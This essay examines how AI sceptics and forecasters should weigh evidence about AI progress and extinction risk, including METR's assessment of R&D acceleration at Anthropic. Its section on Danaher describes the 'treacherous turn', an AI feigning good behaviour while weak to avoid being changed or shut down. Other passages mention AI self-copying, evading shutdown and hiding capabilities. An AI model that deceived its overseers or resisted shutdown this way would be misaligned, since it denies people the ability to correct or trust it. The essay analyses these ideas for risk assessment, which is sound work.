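In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a reply published in November, Pinker (2026) points out that Alexander's estimate makes human extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the next Republican nomination. He also mocks the date in *AI 2027*, which was then about six weeks away, though he mentions that 2027 was only the most likely year and that the forecasters' medians were later. But in the passage he quotes from the scenario, the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, so the arrival of 2027 can't refute that prediction.

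According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker dismissed figures like Alexander's as "moods with decimal points". The complaint is fair for any figure whose author can't say where it came from. But "preposterous" also implies a probability, one close to zero, so if Pinker wants Alexander to show how he got 20 per cent, he should explain his own estimate too.

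Robbins, writing in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, finds that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Alexander also wants international agreements to slow AI down, so the two do disagree, but less than a challenge to a duel would suggest.

The charge of credulity partly fits Pinker. He is clearly not guilty of criti-hype, because he has rejected the industry's account of its products more often than he has believed it. But he relied on an unstated forecast when he treated GPT-3's failures as a guide to what later models would do, and he risks making an isolated demand for rigour when he objects to other people's probabilities. Unlike the security guard, he does not always say no, since he now acknowledges several dangers that he might once have dismissed.

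### When the charge proves too much

Calling a sceptic credulous doesn't make a forecast more likely. If Kaplan has no good reason for comparing AI with aliens, his low estimate is unsupported, but Alexander's estimate is no better supported than before. An enthusiast who responds to a criticism with "you have faith too" hasn't answered it.

The charge is also very easy to make. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), Alexander answered people who said that technologists fear AI because they see their own ruthless companies in it. He showed that anyone can find such resemblances by suggesting that physicists believe in black holes because star physicists help science departments suck up all the money that should go to the arts. Black holes exist anyway. The same caution applies to describing sceptics as a tribe with its own dogmas, since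 every group of people who agree about something looks a little like a tribe.

The charge of credulity has four versions, and at least one can be made against almost anybody. People can be accused of believing hype if they think AI is powerful, or of assuming that nothing ever changes if they think it isn't. The charge carries weight only if the person making it can describe what scepticism without credulity would look like.

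The charge also doesn't apply to people who have suspended judgment. The philosopher Dan Williams expects a technological revolution at least as large as the industrial one, but in Mounk's *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us* he says it is very difficult to have much confidence about how the revolution will unfold. He declines to forecast the details, so he can hardly be relying on an unstated forecast about them. The charge would apply only if he acted or argued as though one outcome were settled.

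### Examined doubt and habit

We can look for signs of credulity in what sceptics do with their opinions, since we can't see how they reached them. The same signs apply to people who believe forecasts.

Someone who has examined a subject gives different answers to different claims about it. We could ask a sceptic how likely it is that AI will do most routine programming by 2028, that AGI will exist by 2040, and that the world economy will be doubling every year by 2040. These claims differ enormously in how hard they are to believe. A sceptic who dismisses all three equally as nonsense is probably reacting to the subject rather than to each claim. Hanania clearly judges claims separately, since he thinks AI is improving very quickly but still doubts its economic effects.

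It is also a good sign if a sceptic can say what they expect instead. Others can argue with a claim like "I think growth will stay near 2 per cent, because hospitals and builders will adopt AI slowly". "We've heard all this before" may be true, but there is little in it to argue with.

A reader can check how the sceptic treats evidence that supports their view. A sceptic who spends three paragraphs on the flaws of a study that found rapid progress should spend at least one on the flaws of the study that found none.

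Conceding an important point to an opponent is harder to fake, since it may annoy the sceptic's own side. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, accepted that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it soon. A sceptic who has never conceded anything may have been right every time, but more likely wasn't keeping track.

How sceptics respond to a mistake is probably the best sign of whether they are being credulous. A careful sceptic asks which of their other opinions depended on the one that failed, rather than just saying "I underestimated language models" and keeping the same conclusion. Pinker may be entitled to keep his view that intelligent machines needn't want to dominate us, because he never based it on the weakness of GPT-3. But he would have to give up any confidence about future models that came from watching the old ones fail to count trophies.

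## What evidence should change a sceptic's mind?

Sceptics and forecasters can explain away almost any event after it happens, so it helps if they say beforehand what would count against them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is a good example. The author thinks Anthropic's AI is very unlikely to be as useful to the company as having its employees do everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times the speed, but says in the full title that they "would radically shorten" their timelines if it were.

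Anyone who would raise their credence on seeing some piece of evidence must lower it if the evidence doesn't appear. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 60 per cent chance, and would go up to 80 per cent if AI caused large job losses by 2029. Her present figure has to be the average of the figures she would hold with and without the losses, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. If she thinks the losses have an even chance of happening, their absence must bring her down to 40 per cent. If she thinks they have only a 10 per cent chance, their absence brings her down to about 58. She can honestly say she expected no large job losses only if she would have been surprised to see them.

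### Moving the standard, moving the date

Sceptics can avoid admitting a mistake by choosing a harder test whenever a machine passes the old one, but changing the test is sometimes justified. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. Deep Blue later beat the world champion but could not hold a conversation, so it was reasonable to conclude that chess takes less general intelligence than Hofstadter had thought.

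A sceptic who drops a test because a machine passed it without general intelligence should name the next test before a machine passes that one. They should also trust their sense of what is hard for machines a little less. A sceptic who has moved from chess to Go, then to essays, then to research mathematics may have been right each time that the machine wasn't AGI, but they have repeatedly been wrong about what a machine without general intelligence could do. In 2023 Douglas Hofstadter said that language models had undermined some of his deepest beliefs about the mind.

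Changing a forecast date isn't a fault in itself, but a forecaster who always moves it later should be more worrying, because if you can predict which way you will next revise a forecast, you should revise it now. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both ways. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the dates more than a year earlier, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made them slightly earlier again.

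### Danaher on doomsayers and sceptical theists

Some warnings about AI come with an explanation of why we shouldn't expect to see signs of danger. The philosopher John Danaher (2015) examined one of these, Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. In this scenario, from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an AI with dangerous aims behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise change it or switch it off, and acts on those aims only when nobody can stop it. Years of good behaviour would therefore not prove that the AI was safe.

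Danaher compares this with a religious reply to the problem of evil. Atheists argue that if we can find no good reason why a child should die in pain, there probably isn't one, and so there is probably no God who is both good and all-powerful. Sceptical theists answer that God understands so much more than we do that we shouldn't expect to see his reasons. Critics object that if God may have unknown reasons for anything, he may have an unknown reason to deceive us, so believers can no longer trust what they think he has told them.

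If the possibility of a treacherous turn means that good behaviour is never evidence of safety, then no amount of testing could justify using a powerful AI, and we couldn't be sure that today's systems weren't already hiding what they can do. Danaher thinks this could either reduce the doomsayers' position to absurdity or give people another reason to join them, since a danger is worse if nobody can test for it. He concludes that people arguing about superintelligence need to decide when a mere possibility is enough to support a conclusion.

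Good behaviour is evidence that an AI is safe if a dangerous AI would be less likely to behave as well. Suppose a safe AI passes a set of tests 95 per cent of the time, and a dangerous one, which is good but not perfect at deception, passes 60 per cent of the time. A pass is then about 1.6 times as likely from a safe AI as from a dangerous one, and a failure is 8 times as likely from a dangerous AI as from a safe one. People who fear a treacherous turn can answer Danaher by naming tests that a deceptive AI would find hard to pass, such as researchers examining its internal workings while it answers, but they then have to be somewhat reassured when an AI passes.

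Sceptics sometimes say that a model which gives the right answer has only imitated its training data. This suspicion is often fair, and researchers can test it by giving the model newly written problems. But a sceptic who would say the same about any correct answer, however new the problem, has made their view as hard to test as the "treacherous turn", the idea that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to turn against people.

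### An experiment in changing minds

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get people who were worried about AI and people who weren't to agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the result of this adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents work on together. Each side had 11 people. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, forecasting and discussing their disagreements.

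The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 per cent to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1 per cent to 0.12 per cent. An existential catastrophe roughly means extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap between the two groups by about one percentage point.

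The researchers found little sign that the groups disagreed because they had misunderstood each other or hadn't taken the discussion seriously. The two sides also expected fairly similar things over the next few years, which meant that few events before 2030 could favour one side much more than the other. They differed more about the long run, and about how much weight to give theoretical arguments against the slow pace of most past change. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. So part of the disagreement was about the timing and severity of the harm.

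The study involved only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so we can't infer from it how easily most people change their minds. The sceptics' low starting point also limited how far they could reasonably move in eight weeks. Even evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would have raised their estimate only from 0.12 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

### Putting money on it

People who bet on a forecast have to agree on its terms, and would be embarrassed to reinterpret them later. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil $10,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Three judges will each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and rank level with or above at least two of the people in the judges' rankings.

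*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that GPT-4.5, told to act like a particular kind of person, convinced participants it was human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations. The written terms of Kurzweil and Kapor's bet require two-hour conversations, so both men can see that the bet is still open. Without those terms, Kurzweil's supporters could have claimed victory and Kapor's could have said that this wasn't the real test.

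Scott Alexander has already settled a smaller bet. In June 2022 he bet $100 against a reader called Vitor, who doubted that image generators could soon combine several objects correctly. Alexander wrote five descriptions, including one of a raven with a key in its mouth on the shoulder of a woman in a library. To win, he needed an AI to draw at least three of the five correctly by June 2025, with ten attempts at each. He claimed victory after three months, but the pictures showed robots instead of people, so Vitor objected and Alexander withdrew the claim. Shortly before the deadline, OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five correctly. Because the terms were specific, Vitor could contest the early claim but had no grounds to dispute the final result.

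Bets are less useful for forecasts of extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got around this by paying Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky agreed to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world hadn't ended by 2030. The terms seem to suggest that Yudkowsky thought doom more likely than not, but he also joked that he wanted Caplan's perfect betting record on the side of survival. People may bet such small amounts for fun or publicity, so a bet is better evidence of what both sides agreed would settle the question than of what either believes.

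### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Whether AI can greatly speed up AI research is central to the singularity hypothesis. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic investigating whether AI had begun to do this, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports its findings. Since November 2026, sceptics have had to decide what to make of this important evidence, which they can't check.

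Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held roughly fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR based its main measurement on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", 2026) that the score of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The next table compares this with METR's other estimates.

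| Basis of the estimate | Rate since October 2025 compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do, in which case the comparison with those companies is misleading. A sceptic may reasonably give the 1.4 a good deal of weight until someone finds out which explanation is right.

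An earlier Anthropic document gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three such models, which finished training between July and October. Outsiders couldn't test any of them when METR's assessment appeared.

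### Is AI causing the speed-up?

Progress could have accelerated because Anthropic used more computing power, hired more people or had some good ideas. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, but 凤凰网 notes that the public version leaves out the specific evidence for this. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, while other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It stressed that this estimate was very uncertain.

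In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model gave much larger figures, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's productivity isn't the same as the speed of a whole company. The polls therefore don't establish the real fourfold gain that, according to Redwood Research, would radically shorten its author's timelines.

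METR's researchers disagree about how to measure this. In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's claim that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed a line of code was still worth as much as before, and calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed. If AI writes longer programs to do the same job, eight times as much code could be worth much less than eight times as much.

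METR's interviews suggested that AI was mainly helping human researchers improve AI and couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training alone, although there were "signs of life". METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view had changed several times as it learned more.

METR also gave reasons its estimate could be too high. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a computer can mark, and not extend to messier work. The years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal rate look fast. But if AI takes over more research tasks, the speed-up could soon be larger than METR's figure.

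### How forecasters reacted

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that if METR was right, AI alone was speeding progress up to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Attributing 80 per cent of the extra speed to AI gives roughly this figure. They put this speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026.

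They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go without it. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. In November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

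Lifland and colleagues reached these dates in several ways. They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which ideas to pursue. They got late 2027 by extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated, and mid-2028 by extending what people say about their own productivity. But most of these methods depend on Anthropic's data or on METR's reading of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

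The team also reran its existing model and kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This method assumes the measurement is right and the rest of the model can still be trusted, although the model had given the measured result less than a 4 per cent chance. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the model gave later dates. The team published quickly, warned of possible errors and reached no firm conclusion about where the model had gone wrong.

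A result that is unlikely under a model is a reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model. Suppose someone completely trusts the 4 per cent figure and thinks METR would report a speed-up like this 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. After reading METR's assessment, they should think there is a 25 per cent chance that the speed-up is real. The AI Futures Project didn't trust its model that much and had other evidence, so it could reasonably assign a higher probability, but how much higher depends on how reliable it thinks METR's estimate is.

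Zvi Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone was surprised, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid acceleration for months. He mentions that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR's 1.4 for all developers is the better estimate, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed there too, the AI speed-up is about 1.3 times, at the top of Greenblatt's range. Whether Greenblatt should have been surprised therefore depends largely on whether 1.4 or 1.9 is the better estimate.

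Mowshowitz also objected to the new forecasts. In a later post, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than possible. He thought that people who changed their minds a great deal in November should have done so months earlier.

Sceptics can find a stronger objection in data from other companies. Naam argues that the length of research task OpenAI's agents could complete at work with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's time horizon predicted. He used little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable details. Both he and METR could be right if Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, or if AI is improving much faster on clear tasks than on messy ones.

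### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. His reason is plausible, and it explains why the public evidence is weakest on what is causing the acceleration.

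The cuts limit what readers can check more than what METR could conclude, because METR saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it. But Anthropic also withheld a small amount of relevant information from METR, and METR depends on companies for future access, either of which could have affected its conclusions. Bot Mutiny adds that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

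METR has criticised Anthropic often enough that it is unlikely to be simply deferring to the company. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

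Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it a reason to look impressive. But its public statements had been more modest than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of its August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR used figures from the private version to calculate 1.97 for one indicator. A company trying to exaggerate its progress would be unlikely to have chosen the public wording.

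We often rely on experts who have seen confidential evidence. Patients take medicines that a regulator approved after reading trial data the patients will never see. But a drug regulator can demand the data and refuse approval, whereas METR was there by invitation and could do neither. Sceptics should therefore trust METR's conclusions less than a regulator's, but shouldn't treat them as worthless.

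Suppose that, before METR reported that AI was causing most of a near-doubling in Anthropic's progress, a sceptic gave that claim a 20 per cent chance. Allowing for everything that could have misled METR, they think it would be four times as likely to report the claim if it were true as if it were false. They should now give the claim a 50 per cent chance. Suppose they also think a superhuman AI researcher has a 30 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if the claim is true, and a 4 per cent chance if it is false. Their forecast for its arrival by then should rise from about 9 per cent to 17 per cent. If Anthropic published the evidence and it raised their confidence in the claim to 90 per cent, the forecast should rise to about 27 per cent.

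This sceptic still thinks a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 is unlikely, but has nearly doubled their estimate of the probability because of a document they can't fully check. Someone who doesn't change their estimate at all must think METR would have been equally likely to report the speed-up if it weren't happening. That is hard to believe, given METR's disagreements with Anthropic.

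### What to watch for next

Before any of the following results come in, a sceptic can write down how much each would change their mind.

| Later observation | Would support METR's estimate | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' tests of Anthropic's new models over the next year | Scores rise at nearly twice the rate before October 2025 | Scores rise at close to the old rate |
| AI's success on messy research tasks | Rises about as fast as test scores | Falls further behind test scores |
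| Similar investigations at other laboratories | Progress speeds up where researchers rely on AI most | Heavy use of AI brings little speed-up |
| A review of the removed evidence by people outside METR | They also attribute most of the speed-up to AI | They find another cause or an important bottleneck |

Outside tests of the new models are probably the easiest evidence to get, but a rise of about 1.4 times the old rate would leave the argument largely unchanged. We would learn more about the cause by reviewing the removed evidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena would give a second group access without the company's permission.

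McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. It may contain useful new figures, but if it only reaches the same conclusion as METR it will add little, since both used the same data. Revenue is easier for outsiders to follow. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 it covers. But better sales and wider adoption can also raise revenue, so revenue growth is weak evidence about how fast research is going.

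The AI Futures Project has forecast a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. If none exists by then, that should count against the forecast, though only modestly if the project gave it little more than an even chance. The project also assumes that nobody substantially slows development on purpose, which is a reasonable assumption to make when companies are discussing doing so. To prevent an argument in 2028, the project should say now how long a pause, and at how many companies, would violate that assumption.

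## Does doubt about a forecast justify setting it aside?

After weighing the evidence, a sceptic may still think a forecast is unlikely to come true. That doesn't by itself settle what to do about it, since people often prepare for things they don't expect, as most do when they insure their houses against fire.

People who agree about a probability can also want opposite policies. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, has said he probably agrees, as TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reports. But Hinton said in 2023 that companies shouldn't scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it, while Musk thinks the probable good outcome outweighs the bad one. They must disagree about something else,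 such as how much good AI will do or how much danger is acceptable in return.

Some people act on a risk without estimating its probability. When Fortune (2026) asked Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind how likely extinction was, she answered "It's not zero" and said that anything beyond that would be a guess. She still thought it would be irresponsible not to talk about the danger. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues instead that we ought to dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence. Dismissing a forecast could mean not believing it or not preparing for it, and doubt supports not believing it much more directly than not preparing for it.

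### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor made a detailed case against using such forecasts. They object to governments acting on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, though not to academics or companies making them. They think a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's guess isn't good enough.

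Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to defend a probability. One is to use past cases, as a car insurer does. Choosing a different set of past drivers might change the insurer's estimate by 20 per cent. For extinction by AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these cases about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

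A forecaster can also rely on theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of how AI would escape human control.

That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent. These people can't all be close to the truth, but we can't tell from the spread whether the typical estimate is too high or too low.

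Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record elsewhere can't show whose estimate to trust. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good except that they never give a probability below 1 per cent. If the two answer different sets of questions, it would take around a hundred million questions to show reliably, using the logarithmic score, that the first is better. Using different questions exaggerates the difficulty. If both answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on events with a probability below 1 per cent, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, including about 1,000 on those rare events. But nobody has a record anywhere near that long on AI disasters.

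Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to predict milestones, such as effects on jobs, instead of estimating the risk of extinction. They want governments to choose policies that would do more good than harm even if that risk is negligible. They also want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, saying these restrictions would probably increase the danger.

The claim that restrictions would increase the risk is itself a forecast about a situation without precedent. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, asks by how much, and a reader of the original essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident of this if nobody can estimate such things. They do give reasons, for example that restrictions would leave many users dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses, but forecasters who fear extinction also give reasons.

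Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, also argues that numbers make beliefs easier to examine. One of her examples unintentionally supports this, because its numbers reveal a mistake. She imagines someone who gives extinction by AI a one in a million chance, but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1 per cent chance. The figures are inconsistent, because 1 per cent of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate for extinction. If the person had just called each of these outcomes "very unlikely", nobody could have found the mistake.

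### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander describes the fallacy as arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine.

He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen. In an essay that The Free Press republished as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), Cowen pointed out that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press when it first appeared. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, under which every specific scenario is unlikely, and concluded that we should "take the plunge".

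Alexander asks us to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could say what it would do, but few people would conclude it was harmless. Someone might answer that none of humanity's hundred or so major inventions has killed everyone, so the base rate for AI killing everyone is about zero. Alexander replies that each time a more intelligent human species appeared, the older one died out, which would make the base rate about 100 per cent. Neither comparison is obviously right.

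It also does not help to list a hundred things the aliens might want and give extinction a 1 per cent chance because it is one item on the list. Anyone could halve that figure by adding another hundred harmless possibilities.

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is no better. He says we should assign a 50 per cent chance to a statement we know nothing about. But "AI kills everyone", "AI rules over everyone" and "AI changes little" can't all have a 50 per cent chance, since at most one can be true. Ignorance alone doesn't support a high estimate of the danger any more than a low one.

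Cowen's essay makes a better argument than the fallacy Alexander describes. He argued that decades of relative calm were ending anyway, so stopping AI would not keep the world as it was, and he had funded some research on making AI safe. These are reasons for choosing one action over another, and they don't depend on the risk being zero. But if nobody can foresee the consequences of AI, Cowen can't foresee that the good effects will "considerably outweigh the bad", as he predicted.

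### Chappell's case for precaution

The philosopher Richard Chappell starts from uncertainty too, but in *X-Risk Agnosticism* he concludes that we should take some precautions. If he lived near a nuclear power station, he would put the chance of a catastrophic failure in his lifetime below one in a thousand and still want the station to employ safety engineers.

Chappell doesn't know which method of estimating global catastrophes to trust, so he divides his credence among several. Suppose someone gives 90 per cent credence to a model on which the risk is 0.01 per cent, and 10 per cent to a model on which it is 10 per cent. Their overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 10, or about 1 per cent. Nearly all of it comes from the second model, which they think is probably wrong. To get an estimate below 0.02 per cent, they would have to give that model less than about a one in 1,000 chance of being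 right.

A critic can reply that the overall estimate depends on how much credence the gloomy model deserves. If it deserves 1 per cent instead of 10, the estimate falls to about 0.11 per cent. Chappell himself leans towards 1 per cent, for all global catastrophes this century, not just those from AI, and admits that his figures are "basically made-up numbers". His argument is a good reason not to treat the risk as zero, but we can't use it to judge whether 0.1 or 5 per cent is closer to the truth.

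In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, Chappell argues that even a 1 per cent chance that people will, within a decade, build a technology humanity might not survive calls for urgent research and precaution. One commenter gave the technology a much lower probability, but added that even 1 per cent wouldn't justify more work on AI safety, because companies and governments already take the risk seriously and nobody can usefully study a machine that doesn't exist. Someone who accepts Chappell's probability could still make this second objection, because it concerns the proposed action.

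### Two precautions at 2 and 20 per cent

A simple rule for deciding on a precaution is to take it if

probability of the catastrophe × share of the risk removed × harm > cost

Suppose a catastrophe would do £1,000 billion of harm. One person gives it a 2 per cent chance and another gives it 20 per cent. They consider two precautions separately.

| | Cheap precaution | Expensive precaution |
|---|---|---|
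| Cost | £1 billion | £50 billion |
| Share of the risk removed | One-tenth | One-half |
| Expected harm avoided at 2% | £2 billion | £10 billion |
| Expected harm avoided at 20% | £20 billion | £100 billion |
| Worth taking if the probability is above | 1% | 10% |

Both people should take the cheap precaution, so they needn't settle their disagreement first. Only the person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent should take the expensive precaution. A third person, who puts it at 0.5 per cent, should take neither.

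The decision also depends on how well a precaution works. If the cheap precaution removes only a hundredth of the risk, it is worth taking only when the probability is above 10 per cent, so the person who puts it at 2 per cent should reject it. The commenter could therefore accept Chappell's 1 per cent and still reject his conclusion.

### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

If the harm in this example were a million times greater, the expensive precaution would be worth taking at any probability above one in ten million. Some people put the harm of extinction even higher, because it would prevent all the lives that might follow. By this reasoning, almost any threat to humanity's survival could justify almost any expense.

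Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything we give up by believing. Chappell shares part of their worry: when someone claims that the stakes are astronomical, he is inclined to give the claim a proportionately negligible probability because of it. He thinks the stakes of human extinction are much more credible, but he still rejects spending 99.9 per cent of the world's resources on preventing it.

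The comparison is fair to someone who argues from a one in a billion chance, but less fair to someone who gives extinction a 1 per cent chance, because we routinely take precautions against smaller risks. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that when billions of lives are at stake, even a 1 per cent chance seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. But anyone who counts small chances of disaster from developing AI also has to count those from stopping, including any chance that stopping in some countries would leave the most powerful AI with a reckless government.

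### Policies that hold up under several forecasts

Policymakers can depend less on probabilities by looking for policies that make sense under several forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "no regret" policies, including early warning systems, more technical expertise in government and legal protection for whistleblowers.

People with very different forecasts agree on some policies. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the *AI 2027* team support whistleblower protection, independent audits and rules requiring AI companies to disclose their safety measures. They also agree that today's AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

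Other policies would help if one forecast is right but do harm if another is. Releasing powerful models for anyone to use may prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but it would make a dangerous superintelligence harder to contain. Restricting the models would make containment easier but might leave too much power with those companies. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that a compromise will work. They would cautiously encourage open releases for now, which makes sense only if they think an uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely or some way off.

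A policy that people agree on may also be inadequate. In the example above, the person who puts the risk at 20 per cent would still put it at 18 per cent after the cheap precaution.

When economists who study climate policy can't agree on probabilities, they can compare options by regret, meaning how much worse an option turns out than the best one would have been. They choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The next table applies this method to a government that can choose only one option and doesn't know whether 2 or 20 per cent is right.

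| Option | Regret if 2% is right | Regret if 20% is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £1 billion | £50 billion | £50 billion |
| Cheap precaution | None | £31 billion | £31 billion |
| Expensive precaution | £41 billion | None | £41 billion |

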